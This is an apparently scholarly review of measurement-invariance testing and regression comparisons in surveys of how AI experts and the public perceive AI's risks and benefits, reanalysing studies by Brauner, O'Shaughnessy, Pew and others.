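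Li and colleagues' scale passes the test of full scalar invariance on CFI and RMSEA but fails it on chi-square. They reported this as "partial" scalar invariance, but in this literature that term means that the analyst let some intercepts differ between groups, and they held all 12 equal. Their degrees of freedom rose by 10 at this step, which is the rise expected when 12 equal intercepts add 12 constraints and letting one group have its own average on each of the two attitudes removes 2.

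The CFI rule was far more lenient in this case. For CFI to fall by more than 0.010 at the scalar step, χ² would have had to rise by about 33. If the intercepts were equal, a rise that large would happen less than once in a thousand studies.

These models treat answers from 1 to 5 as ordinary numbers. A model for ordered answers estimates thresholds, the points at which a respondent's inclination to agree is strong enough for the next answer up. A question with four possible answers has three thresholds, and the scalar step holds these equal across groups instead of the intercepts. *Random Permutation Testing Applied to Measurement Invariance Testing with Ordered-Categorical Indicators*, by Kite, Jorgensen and Chen, found that the standard chi-square difference test for such models detects nonexistent differences too often unless samples are large, particularly when the thresholds are asymmetric.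 Questions about AI catastrophe could easily have asymmetric thresholds, because many respondents answer near one end of the scale.

Kite and colleagues evaluate an alternative that needs no theoretical distribution for χ². The analyst randomly shuffles the "expert" and "public" labels among respondents, refits the models and records the rise in χ². Repeating this many times shows what rises chance alone produces, and the analyst counts how many are at least as large as the rise in the real data.

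### When only some questions differ

If a step fails, the analyst can look for the questions responsible. Barbara Byrne, Richard Shavelson and Bengt Muthén argued in 1989 that groups can still be comparable when some parameters differ, provided that the model allows for those differences. The comparison then relies on the questions whose parameters are equal. In the earlier example, where experts scored 0.6 lower than the public on one of four questions, freeing that question's intercept removed the false gap in this way.

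Analysts usually choose which parameters to free from modification indices, which estimate how much dropping each constraint would lower χ². Akhter and Shaheen freed parameters with an index above 10 and followed a common rule that at least two questions per attitude must keep equal parameters.

That rule does not guarantee a correct answer. Suppose experts score 0.6 lower than the public on two of the four questions and the same on the other two. The two groups may be equally worried, with the first two questions making experts appear less worried than they are. Or experts may be less worried by 0.6, with the other two questions making them appear more worried than they are. Both models keep two questions as anchors and fit equally well, but the first implies no difference in attitude and the second implies a difference of 0.6. The analyst can only choose between them by considering what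 the questions mean to each group.

With alignment, which Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén introduced in 2014, the analyst does not have to decide in advance which questions to free. The method starts with the configural model and chooses each group's average attitude and variance so that the loadings and intercepts differ as little as possible overall. Each difference counts roughly in proportion to its square root, so the method tends to leave a few large differences rather than many small ones.

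In the example with one odd question, if experts and the public are assumed to be equally worried, one intercept differs by 0.6 and the alignment loss is √0.6, or about 0.77. If experts are instead assumed to be less worried by 0.15, the raw gap averaged over the four questions, one intercept differs by 0.45 and three by 0.15. The loss is then 0.67 + 3 × 0.39, or about 1.83. The first loss is smaller, so the alignment estimate is equal worry. Minimising squared differences would give a gap of 0.15.

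Alignment works well if most questions work the same way in both groups. Asparouhov and Muthén designed it for comparing many groups, such as dozens of countries, where a question that works differently in one country can still work the same way in most of the others. Comparing experts with the public involves only two groups, which provides much less information about which questions work differently.

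### A hundred experts and a thousand lay people

Studies typically survey far fewer experts than lay people. Brauner and colleagues, for example, compared 119 experts with 1,100 members of the German public. Such a small expert sample makes estimates of the experts' intercepts and loadings imprecise. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 1, and the experts' intercept on one question is 0.2 lower than the public's. With 100 experts and 1,000 lay people, a test of that single difference would detect it only about half the time. Loadings are just as uncertain, because analysts estimate them from correlations. If two questions correlate at 0.5 in a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. With 1,000 respondents, it runs from 0.45 to 0.55.

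Yoon and Lai (2018), in *Testing Factorial Invariance With Unbalanced Samples*, warn that severely unequal group sizes can also hide violations of invariance, because the fit of a multi-group model is an average over the groups, weighted by their size. Suppose the public and experts have the same attitude, but the intercept on a question is 2.0 for the public and 1.4 for experts. With 1,000 lay people and 100 experts, the best shared intercept is about 1.95, which is almost right for the public but wrong by 0.55 for the experts. The average squared error per respondent is 0.030. With equal groups, the shared intercept would be 1.7 and the average squared error would be 0.090, three times as large.

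The table below extends this calculation to other sample sizes. The expected rise in χ² from a given difference in intercepts is proportional to the effective number, n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The last column assumes that the questions correlate equally strongly in both groups.

| Experts | Public | Effective number | Fall in CFI, relative to equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
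| 100 | 100 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 91 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 95 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 167 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 333 | 0.89 |

Surveying another 1,000 members of the public barely improves the chi-square test and makes the CFI rule less likely to detect a problem. A difference that would lower CFI by 0.015 when the groups are the same size, enough to fail the CFI rule, lowers it by only 0.005 with 100 experts and 1,000 lay people, and by less than 0.003 with 100 experts and 2,000 lay people. Surveying another 100 experts would help far more than surveying another 1,000 lay people, but experts are much harder to recruit.

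Yoon and Lai propose subsampling, in which the analyst compares the 100 experts with a random 100 of the lay respondents and repeats this with new draws. Equal group sizes let CFI respond fully to a difference in measurement, but the effective sample size falls from 91 to 50, which weakens the chi-square test. Repetition averages out chance variation among the lay subsamples but not in the expert sample, because every comparison uses the same 100 experts.

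A small expert sample also makes it harder to estimate how attitudes relate to each other. *Correcting for Unreliability and Partial Invariance* describes a two-stage method. The analyst first uses a measurement model that allows for partial invariance to estimate each respondent's attitude and the uncertainty of that estimate, then uses both in a separate model of how the attitudes are related. In simulations with small samples, this method was more accurate than estimating everything at once and produced a solution more often.

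Whatever method they use, researchers should report how large the parameter differences are. "Scalar invariance held" could mean that the intercepts were equal or that the sample was too small to show a difference. It would be more useful to report, for example, that experts' intercept on one question was 0.6 lower than the public's (95% interval 0.4 to 0.8), and that this lowered their average on a four-question scale by 0.15. If the survey found a gap in attitudes of 1.0, an intercept effect of 0.15 hardly matters, but if the gap was 0.2, most of it may come from that one question.

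### Little knowledge of AI against moderate knowledge

The tests described here do not compare AI experts with the general public. The respondents are students, users of AI tools, office workers and ordinary adults, and any measures of their AI knowledge are self-ratings. If a scale works differently for two groups of trainee teachers, it may well do so for AI researchers and the public, who differ far more, but a scale working equally well for both groups of trainees is only weak evidence that it would for researchers and the public.

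*Psychometric validation of the Turkish Brief General AI Self-Efficacy Scale* (Çelik Demirci, Besalti and Kul, 2026) tested a six-question scale of AI self-efficacy, which is confidence in one's own ability to use AI, on trainee teachers at seven Turkish universities. The scale passed every step between women and men. The paper also compared 700 trainees who reported no knowledge or basic knowledge of AI with 176 who reported moderate knowledge. Making the loadings equal across these two groups lowered CFI from 0.977 to 0.968, a fall of 0.009, which is just within the limit.

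The loadings, however, were much lower in the group with less knowledge, and some were negative, which would mean that more confident people agreed less with a statement expressing confidence. Çelik Demirci and colleagues rightly gave more weight to the loadings than to the index. They concluded that the scale may work differently at different levels of knowledge, and advised caution in comparing averages. They report no test of the thresholds for these two groups.

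The published averages and standard deviations suggest how the loadings could differ so much while CFI barely changed. In the full sample of 941, the six questions had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another and each had a standard deviation of about 0.75, so each person's average across the six questions must have had a standard deviation of about 0.56. That figure fell to 0.32 once Çelik Demirci and colleagues removed 65 trainees who had reported in-depth knowledge. For it to fall that far, the remaining 876 people's answers to different questions must have been only weakly correlated, at roughly 0.1 on average. Much of the scale's apparent coherence came from the 65 trainees, most of whom had chosen the highest answer to all six questions.

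When answers hardly correlate, loadings are close to zero and some will be negative by chance. A metric model can still fit such answers, because it holds the loadings equal across groups but lets the variance of the attitude differ. If that variance is tiny in the group with less knowledge, the model predicts tiny covariances there, as in the data. If this explanation is right, the scale measures hardly anything in people who know little about AI, rather than a different attitude, and CFI is a poor way to detect this.

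The 65 people whom Çelik Demirci and colleagues removed are also the ones who matter most for a comparison with experts. Without them, the "high" group in the invariance test contains nobody who claimed more than moderate knowledge. The researchers treated the 65 people's answers as a response bias, since 63% gave the highest possible answer to every self-efficacy question and 62% gave the lowest possible answer to every anxiety question. Some were probably clicking through the questionnaire, but a person who knows AI well might honestly be confident in every respect and anxious in none. A scale on which such people all get the maximum score cannot distinguish between them.

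### Heavy and light users of language models

AlShakhsi, Yankouskaya and colleagues came closer to measuring perceived risk in *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version of the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale*. Two of the scale's five statements measure acceptance of language models and three measure fear, including the fear that the models will destroy humankind and the fear that they will cause many job losses. The 576 respondents answered once about language models in general and once about the model they used most. The researchers compared 153 heavy users with 423 lighter users and reported that both versions of the scale were invariant at every level, from configural to strict.

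Their own figures are less clear. They set a limit of 0.010 for the fall in CFI, but it fell by 0.012 in the general version when they made the intercepts equal, and by 0.019 in the version about the respondent's main model when they made the loadings equal. When they presented these results, they gave the limit as 0.010 to 0.020. The chi-square difference tests showed no problem at either step. Li and colleagues had the opposite result, with CFI passing and chi-square failing.

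A fixed cutoff of 0.010 for the fall in CFI was fairly strict for the five general statements about language models and extremely lenient for Li and colleagues' Chinese ATTARI-12. The denominator in the CFI formula was about 240 for the five statements and about 2,330 for the ATTARI-12. For the five statements, a rise of about 5.4 in χ² at the scalar step was therefore enough to lower CFI by 0.010, and chance would produce such a rise about one time in seven if the intercepts were truly equal. For the ATTARI-12, the probability that chance would lower CFI by that much was below one in a thousand.

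Another reason to distrust the changes in CFI for the language-model scale is that CFI for the general version rose from 0.923 to 0.966 when AlShakhsi and colleagues also made the error variances equal. Extra constraints cannot bring a model closer to the data, but CFI could still rise because the researchers corrected each model's χ² for non-normal answers, and the correction differs from model to model. The same correction could have exaggerated the falls in CFI. The chi-square difference tests allow for this, so they are the better evidence here, but with 153 people in the smaller group they could have missed moderate differences.

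The groups were also more alike than their labels imply. Everyone in the study already used language models. AlShakhsi and colleagues split participants at the median use score, which was 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and describe the "low" group as moderate-to-frequent users. The sample did not include people who avoid AI altogether, who may fear it most.

### Students of different subjects

Akhter and Shaheen give an example of partial invariance in the proper sense. They surveyed 482 university students in Pakistan about their use of AI tools, motivation, support from other students, wellbeing and satisfaction with their studies, and compared 289 STEM students with 193 others. When they constrained all the intercepts to be equal across the two groups, CFI and RMSEA stayed within their limits, but SRMR rose by 0.018, more than the 0.015 allowed. The model passed after they freed two loadings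 and three intercepts.

Both freed loadings were for questions about AI, one of which asked whether AI tools were part of the student's regular study routine. Akhter and Shaheen think the loadings differ because the two groups use AI to different extents in their courses. The same explanation might apply to AI experts, who use AI as part of their job. The freed intercepts were for questions about motivation and wellbeing, so they don't show whether the groups' average attitudes to AI are comparable.

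The study reports the same tests in two tables with different results. For the configural model fitted to STEM and other students, χ² is 1,112 in one table and 832 in the other. The study therefore illustrates the method well but is weak evidence of how much these two groups of students differ.

### What happens when the question is about humanity

Talik and colleagues traced their scale's failure at the metric step to one question, whether AI technology is positive for humanity. The other three ask whether AI will improve the respondent's life, whether it will improve their work, and whether they will use it in future. Making all four loadings equal across Poland, the UK and the US lowered CFI by only 0.003 but raised RMSEA by 0.031, twice the limit. The model passed once they freed the loading of the humanity question. They suggest that views of AI's value to oneself and to humanity may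 be two separate attitudes. Expert surveys on AI risk mostly ask about humanity, while the public may form opinions of AI mainly from using it, so a short scale that mixes the two could easily work differently for experts and the public.

The failure at the scalar step, where CFI fell by 0.025, is harder to interpret. Making four intercepts equal in three countries adds eight constraints, and letting two of the countries have their own average attitude removes two, so the scalar model should have had 15 degrees of freedom, up from 9 in the full metric model. It had 17, which implies that it also forced the three countries to have the same average attitude, so a real difference in attitudes would look like a failure of invariance. The question about whether people would use AI in future would probably have failed anyway. On a scale from 1 to 10, Americans scored 1.3 points higher than Poles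 on that question, but about half a point higher on the other three.

### Fear of AI as a separate attitude

Differences in what a scale measures can appear in a study of just one group. The ATTARI-12's developers treated it as a measure of one attitude to AI. In *Adaptation of the Japanese Version of the 12-Item Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Fujikawa, Mori and colleagues (2026) found that a model with two attitudes fit the answers of 326 Japanese medical students and junior doctors better than a model with one (CFI of 0.914 against 0.804). Li and colleagues also needed two attitudes to describe their Chinese students' answers. In both studies the favourable statements went with one attitude and the unfavourable statements with the other, so the split may only reflect how people respond to positive and negative wording. Fujikawa and colleagues accept this possibility and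 think a single total score may still be preferable for international comparisons.

About 52% of the trainees agreed that they were afraid of AI, but only 8% agreed that it has more disadvantages than advantages. The statement about fear loaded at just 0.30 on the negative attitude, while most of the other unfavourable statements loaded between 0.59 and 0.78. Fear of AI was apparently compatible with a good opinion of it, at least among people training to be doctors. If that is less true of the general public, a question about fear would measure different things in the two groups. Fujikawa and colleagues did not test invariance, so we can't tell from their data whether it does.

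Yang, Feng and Yang (2026), in *How AI threat perception relates to post-adoptive AI agent engagement*, measured a narrower kind of perceived risk, the threat that AI poses to a person's own career. They surveyed 387 Chinese knowledge workers who had used AI agents for at least six months. Metric invariance held across age, education and region, with almost no change in CFI. This allowed them to compare path coefficients between groups, but comparing averages would also require invariant intercepts, which they did not test. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents were researchers or technology professionals, but they report no test of invariance between this group and the other respondents.

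## How experts and the public weigh AI's risks against its benefits

Two people who agree on how dangerous an AI system is can still disagree about whether it is worth having, because one may care more about the danger. If experts cared less about risk than the public does, their overall judgements would be a poor proxy for the public's, even on topics where both groups saw the same risk. Two studies asked experts and the public the same questions and modelled how people's overall judgement of AI depends on their particular beliefs about it. Only the more recent study asked how risky AI is.

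### Support for AI in 2021

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 students who were finishing a graduate AI course at Georgia Tech. They ran the surveys in April and May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. The students, most of whom already worked in technical jobs, served as the experts.

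All participants first read a short definition of AI, with examples such as spam filters and the diagnosis of skin cancer. They then rated, on five-point scales, whether AI would benefit them personally, whether it would benefit society, and whether they supported its use, its "careful management" and government regulation of it. They answered the same five questions about specific uses, such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, after reading one sentence on each use's promise and one on its dangers. A shared definition makes it less likely that experts and lay people have different technologies in mind. But as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge, the experts probably also drew on knowledge beyond the descriptions.

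| Question about AI in general | Gap between the two averages | Higher group |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the respondent | 1.04 | Experts |
| Benefit to society | 0.82 | Experts |
| Support for use | 1.17 | Experts |
| Support for careful management | 0.28 | Experts |
| Support for government regulation | 0.02 | No significant difference |

The p-value for the gap on regulation was 0.715, which implies a standard error of about 0.05, so the true gap is probably no larger than about 0.15 points. A pollster could have used the students' average in place of the public's on that question, but doing so for support for use would have produced an error of more than a full point. Although the averages on regulation were close, the students were much more likely than the public to want regulation of predictive policing and autonomous weapons.

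### What the structural model covered

To find out what lies behind these answers, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues built an SEM with four latent values, each measured with four questions. The values were individualism (people should look after themselves without help or interference from society), egalitarianism (there should be more equality between social groups), general aversion to risk, and techno-scepticism. In the model, values and demographic characteristics affect perceived benefit, and all of these affect support for AI. For example:

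support for use = b₁ × benefit to self + b₂ × benefit to society + effects of values and demographics + disturbance

The model fit the US public's data adequately by the standards the researchers had set in advance, with a CFI of 0.903 and an RMSEA of 0.059. The fit got worse when they removed groups of paths. CFI fell to 0.822 without the 20 paths from the four values to the five answers about AI, and to 0.882 without the six paths from perceived benefit to support.

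Perceived benefit strongly predicted support for using AI but was much less closely related to support for managing or regulating it. That could explain why the students, who saw far more benefit in AI than the public did, wanted far more use of it yet agreed with the public about regulation. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues could not test this explanation on the students because a sample of 425 was too small for the full model.

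The study is easy to misread on this point because the groups in its multi-group SEM are not its two samples.

| Analysis | Whose answers | What was compared |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement model for the four values | Both samples, fitted separately | Loadings, informally |
| Full SEM | Public only | Models with and without certain paths |
| Multi-group SEM | Public only | Different uses of AI |
| Linear regressions of support on values | Both samples | Effects of values, as an exploratory analysis |

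The multi-group structural equation model held the measurement of the values constant across uses of AI but let the path coefficients differ. Older and more conservative Americans, for example, were less supportive of AI in general but more supportive of its use in predictive policing and weapons. The model provides no evidence on whether experts and the public reason alike.

The value questions had similar loadings in the two samples, which is encouraging but is not a test of metric invariance. The study also reports that the students were 0.53 points less individualistic and 0.51 points less techno-sceptical than the public on standardised scales. Those comparisons require equal intercepts, which similar loadings do not establish. The questions about AI itself were single-item measures, so nobody could test their invariance.

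The causal directions in the model are also assumptions. A person may support AI because she expects to benefit from it, or expect to benefit because she already likes it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues point out that models with different causal directions can reproduce the same covariances, so a good fit doesn't show which model is right. The model explains 47% of the variance in support for use, but they advise caution about this figure because the model reproduced that variable's variance poorly.

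An analyst could try to estimate public answers by adjusting expert answers for the experts' unusual values if those values explained most of the gap. Adding the values to the model raised the explained variance in perceived benefit to self from 13% to 27%. But one of them was techno-scepticism, which includes worry about "where all this technology is leading" and so overlaps closely with attitudes to AI. *Conditional Values* (2026) provides a stricter check on the public, using provisional World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 country samples. It sorts respondents into eleven value profiles without using their attitudes to AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2% across the profiles, so a person's profile can explain at most about 2% of the variance in whether they view AI favourably. Adjusting for broad values alone would therefore leave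 most of a gap as large as the one in the 2021 survey.

The study includes no rating of AI's risks, so it cannot show how anyone weighs them against AI's benefits. The closest variable, general risk aversion, predicted more support for AI, which suggests that it measures something quite different from fear of AI.

### Seventy-one possible developments

Brauner and colleagues did ask about risk in their German study, *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). It appeared as a preprint in December 2024 and in the journal *AI & Society* in April 2026. But Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, dates the survey to early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release.

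Each of the 1,100 members of the public and 119 academics rated 15 scenarios drawn at random from a list of 71. The list ran from "AI promotes innovation" to "AI considers humans as a threat". For each scenario, respondents answered five questions on six-point scales:

- how likely it was within ten years
- how risky it was for them personally
- how harmful it was for society
- how useful it was
- how positive or negative it would be if it came true

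On the study's scale from −100 to +100, neighbouring answers are 40 points apart.

| Average rating | Experts | Public | Experts minus public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 | +12.5 |
| Risk to the respondent | 19.3 | 34.7 | −15.4 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 | +20.5 |
| Value | −4.0 | −19.7 | +15.7 |

All four gaps are statistically significant, but none is much larger than half a step on the answer scale. The published test statistics imply that the gap in risk ratings is about half a standard deviation of people's individual averages. If those averages are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen expert would give a lower average risk rating than a randomly chosen member of the public about 64% of the time.

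The two groups also ranked the scenarios similarly. Their average ratings correlated at 0.855 for value and 0.734 for likelihood, so experts' ratings are a better guide to which developments the public would welcome than to which it expects.

In these results, "perceived risk" means risk to the respondent. The preprint left out the question about harm to society because its answers correlated very strongly with those about personal risk. *Charting the AI perception gap* includes that question and finds no significant gap between experts and the public on it. If answers about societal risk vary about as much as answers about personal risk, an average gap of more than about 6 points would have been significant. The gap on societal risk was therefore probably less than half the 15.4-point gap on personal risk.

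This matters for using experts as a proxy because debates about AI risk mostly concern AI's effects on society, and on that question the experts' overall average was close to the public's. An academic with a secure post and useful technical skills may reasonably think that AI threatens her less than it does other people. A headline that experts find AI less risky would imply that they think it safer for everyone, which their answers do not support.

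### Whether experts give risk less weight

Brauner and colleagues calculated each person's average ratings over the 15 scenarios and fitted an equation to each group separately:

value = intercept + b₁ × risk + b₂ × benefit

The table gives their estimates, with standard errors in brackets. The last two columns compare the groups.

| | Experts | Public | Difference | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.101 (0.024) | −0.036 (0.009) | 0.065 | 2.5 |
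| Weight of risk | −0.195 (0.060) | −0.361 (0.028) | 0.166 | 2.5 |
| Weight of benefit | 0.623 (0.071) | 0.703 (0.025) | 0.080 | 1.1 |

Benefit had about 3.2 times the weight of risk among experts and about 1.9 times among the public. Brauner and colleagues conclude that the two groups weigh risk and benefit differently. Their evidence is a third regression that combines the samples and adds a variable for group membership. That variable's coefficient is 0.044 and statistically significant.

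The combined regression includes a variable that is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, which adds a constant to the second group's predicted value ratings. Its coefficient of 0.044 shows that the groups give slightly different value ratings when their risk and benefit ratings are the same. The regression cannot show whether a given increase in risk matters more to one group, because it uses the same risk and benefit weights for both.

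To compare the weights, an analyst can let them differ in a combined model or work directly from the separate estimates. For risk, the difference divided by its standard error is:

z = 0.166 / √(0.060² + 0.028²) = 0.166 / 0.066 = 2.5

For benefit it is:

z = 0.080 / √(0.071² + 0.025²) = 0.080 / 0.075 = 1.1

If the weights were equal in the two populations, a difference as large as the one for risk would occur by chance about 1% of the time, and one as large as that for benefit about 29% of the time. So Brauner and colleagues are right that risk had less weight in the experts' equation, although the test they cite does not show it. The weight of benefit does not clearly differ between the two groups.

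This calculation assumes that the coefficients are in the original units. One of the preprint's captions describes the effects as standardised, but the assumption is sound because the equations reproduce the average ratings in their original units. For experts, −0.101 − 0.195 × 0.193 + 0.623 × 0.153 is −0.043, or −4.3 points on the 100-point scale, close to the actual average value of −4.0. The published correlations give standardised risk weights of about −0.23 for experts and −0.33 for the public. These differ by only about 1.3 standard errors, so the finding depends on treating a point on the risk scale as the same amount of risk in both groups.

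The correlation between experts' risk and benefit ratings is −0.368 in the journal text but −0.295 in the preprint's table. The preprint's number is probably correct, because only it reproduces the share of variance in value that the equation for experts explained, which was 54.7% after adjusting for the number of predictors.

The experts' ratio of benefit weight to risk weight is 3.2, but its approximate 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 6.4, which includes the public's ratio of 1.9. The interval is wide because the risk weight, the divisor, is small and imprecisely estimated. Petrova reports that benefits influenced the experts' judgements "about three times as strongly" as risks, without indicating how imprecise that figure is.

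### Different ratings matter more than different weights

The public's value rating was 15.7 points lower than the experts'. If different weights caused that gap, putting the public's ratings into the experts' equation should close much of it. The result is:

−0.101 − 0.195 × 0.347 + 0.623 × (−0.052) = −0.201

Putting the public's ratings into the experts' equation gives −20.1 points, almost exactly the public's actual average of −19.7. The experts' lower weight on risk makes the result about 6 points more favourable, but their lower intercept cancels this out. Putting the experts' ratings into the public's equation gives about +0.2 points, more favourable than the experts' actual average of −4.0.

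The public's lower opinion of AI comes from seeing more personal risk and less benefit, and has almost nothing to do with how people combine the two. Together with the average ratings, the coefficient of 0.044 in the combined regression implies that members of the public judge AI about 4 points more favourably than experts who give the same risk and benefit ratings.

A pollster could therefore use the experts' equation in place of the public's, at least for people with views near the average, but not the experts' ratings. The equations diverge for people with extreme views. For someone who gave the highest possible risk rating and a neutral benefit rating, the experts' equation predicts a value of −30 and the public's predicts −40.

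### People who fear AI and scenarios that people fear

Petrova writes that high risk hardly affected an expert's enthusiasm for a tool if the expert also expected it to be very useful. The weights of −0.195 and −0.361 do not support this, because they describe differences between people, namely whether experts who see more risk in AI overall also value it less. Testing whether experts value a risky tool less than a safe one requires comparing their ratings across scenarios.

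Brauner and colleagues answer that question in the preprint's appendix, where they average the ratings for each scenario within each group and fit the same equation to the 71 averages. The weight of risk is −0.483 for experts and −0.504 for the public. If one scenario is 50 points riskier than another and equally beneficial, experts therefore value it about 24 points less and the public about 25 points less. The weights of benefit, 0.795 for experts and 0.710 for the public, do not clearly differ either (z of about 1.6). Brauner and colleagues describe the two risk weights as approximately equal, but then write that these results reaffirm experts' lower sensitivity to risk.

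The correlation between perceived risk and benefit follows the same pattern. Members of the public who saw AI as riskier also tended to see it as less beneficial, and this tendency was much weaker among experts. However, both groups tended to rate riskier scenarios as less beneficial, and the correlation across scenarios was almost the same for experts (−0.534) and the public (−0.524).

Part of the reason may be that the risk question was about risk to the respondent, while the value question did not specify for whom the development would be good or bad. An expert could think a development posed no threat to her but would be bad for the country. Her personal risk rating would then be a poor predictor of her value rating, even if she cared a great deal about risk. The 2021 survey gives some support for this explanation. The students distinguished much more than the public did between AI's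 benefit to themselves and its benefit to society, and the public's answers about the two did not differ significantly for any of the six uses.

Repeating the regression with risk to society in place of personal risk would help test this. If experts then weighed risk as heavily as the public does, there would be no reason to say that they discount it. Brauner and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could do this without a new survey.

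### How much of the experts' wider spread is noise

The experts' average likelihood ratings range more widely across the 71 scenarios than the public's. Brauner and colleagues take this to mean that experts have a more "nuanced" view of what AI will do. Petrova likewise contrasts the experts' varied opinions with the public's ratings, which were nearly all close to a general level of concern.

Some of the difference comes from sample size, and the table gives an estimate of how much. Each person rated 15 of the 71 scenarios, so each scenario had about 25 ratings from experts and 232 from the public. An average of 25 ratings varies more by chance than an average of 232, which spreads the experts' 71 averages further apart even if their underlying views are no more varied.

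| Likelihood ratings | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings per scenario | 119 × 15 / 71 ≈ 25 | 1,100 × 15 / 71 ≈ 232 |
| Standard deviation of the 71 averages | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| Variance of the 71 averages | 1,513 | 847 |
| Standard deviation of ratings of the same scenario | about 56 | about 60 |
| Variance from sampling noise | 56² / 25 ≈ 125 | 60² / 232 ≈ 16 |
| Variance without the noise | 1,388 | 831 |
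| Standard deviation without the noise | 37.3 | 28.8 |

The variance of the experts' averages is 666 units higher than that of the public's, and noise accounts for about 110 of those units, or a sixth. The rest of the difference is probably real. Removing the noise also raises the correlation between the two groups' likelihood ratings from the published 0.73 to about 0.77, so the groups agree slightly more closely on the order.

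A real difference in spread could still have causes other than nuance. Members of the public used the scale about as widely as experts did, with standard deviations of 66.7 and 67.4 for single likelihood ratings. But experts agreed more with each other about a given scenario. The scenario being rated explains about 31% of the variance in experts' ratings and 19% in the public's. Experts may agree more because they know more, had similar training, or read the scenarios more carefully. Random answers could also narrow the public's spread, because they would pull every average towards the middle of the scale. If the public otherwise shared the experts' views, about 23% of its answers would have to be random to produce the narrower spread.

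The 2021 survey makes noise and carelessness less likely as full explanations. All 425 students rated all six AI uses, so chance would typically move each average by only about 0.05 points on the five-point scale. Their views still varied much more between uses than the public's did. The public's answers also stayed similar across uses when O'Shaughnessy and colleagues removed the quarter of respondents who did worst on attention checks.

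### Experts in English, the public in German

Brauner and colleagues gave the questionnaire to the experts in English and to the public in German. They used one question for each rating and did not test measurement invariance.

This problem could affect the average ratings most. If "useful" sounds slightly weaker than the word in the German version, people may choose it more readily. If that moved half the experts up by one answer, their average benefit rating would rise by 20 points, about as much as the whole gap. A consistent habit of avoiding high risk ratings in English is less likely to explain the gap in personal risk, because it should also have produced a gap in risk to society.

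Comparing the two groups' weights is safer than comparing their average ratings, because only a difference in loadings (how much answers change with the underlying perception) could distort the weights. If experts' answers to the risk question moved 1.85 times as much as the public's for the same change in perceived risk, equal underlying weights would produce the published values of −0.195 for experts and −0.361 for the public. But that difference in loadings would probably also have lowered the experts' weight in the analysis of scenarios, where it is almost the same as the public's.

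The median expert took 9.5 minutes to give 75 ratings and answer some questions about themselves, which leaves less than eight seconds per rating. Brauner and colleagues accept that they captured immediate emotional reactions more than considered judgements. This hardly matters for predicting how the public would answer a similar survey. It matters more for learning what experts believe after thinking about a scenario, which is usually the reason for asking them.

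In one of two checks, the researchers repeated the regression with random subsets of 110 members of the public and got similar results. This addresses the concern that the larger public sample dominated the combined regression, but the experts' weights remain imprecise. The same method would have been useful for comparing the spread of the two groups' scenario averages. With as few ratings per scenario as the experts had, the public's averages would have a standard deviation of about 31, still well below the experts' 38.9.

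The other check, in the published article, used only the 77 of the 119 experts who were from Germany. This addresses the objection that the study compares Germans with an international group, but these experts, like the others, answered in English. Randomly giving half of them the German version would have separated the effect of language from the effect of expertise.

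## Where expert and public answers agree and where they differ

In 2024 Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked AI experts and ordinary adults many of the same questions, which lets readers check how well one group's answers would have stood in for the other's. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a public sample of 5,410 US adults who answered between 12 and 18 August 2024. They belong to a standing panel that Pew recruits by drawing home addresses at random, and Pew weighted their answers to match the adult population by gender, race, education, party and other characteristics.

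Pew found experts by listing the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 and searching for their email addresses. Between 14 August and 31 October, 1,013 people answered online after confirming that they lived in the US and that their work related to AI. No reliable figures exist for the make-up of the profession, so Pew left these answers unweighted and warns that they represent only the experts who responded.

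The German scenario study compared average ratings, but Pew reports the share of each group that chose a particular answer. Pew mostly asked one question per subject, so analysts cannot test the comparisons for measurement invariance.

### Faulty information and lost jobs

Most of the figures below appear in Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, a chapter of the same report. "Highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned.

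| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Highly concerned about bias in AI | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
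| Highly concerned about loss of human connection | 37% | 57% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs within 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Expect AI to harm them personally | 15% | 43% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |

Experts and the public gave similar answers about bias, inaccurate information and weak oversight, but very different ones about work and about whether AI will do the country good. This may be because anyone who uses a chatbot can see it make mistakes, whereas job losses are a forecast, and one that threatens a call-centre worker more than a conference speaker. That can't fully explain the pattern, because the public was also more worried than experts about impersonation and the misuse of personal data, which already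 happen.

Some of the close matches depend on which experts were surveyed. The share of experts who lacked confidence in companies was within 4 points of the public's. Among experts at universities it was 60%, within a point of the public figure, but among those at private companies it was 39%, 20 points below it.

Among both experts and the public, 38% said that the growing use of AI in daily life made them equally concerned and excited, but most of the others leaned in opposite directions. Of all experts, 47% were more excited and 15% more concerned, compared with 11% and 51% of the public. Someone using the expert answers as a proxy for public opinion would have wrongly concluded that excitement was more common than concern.

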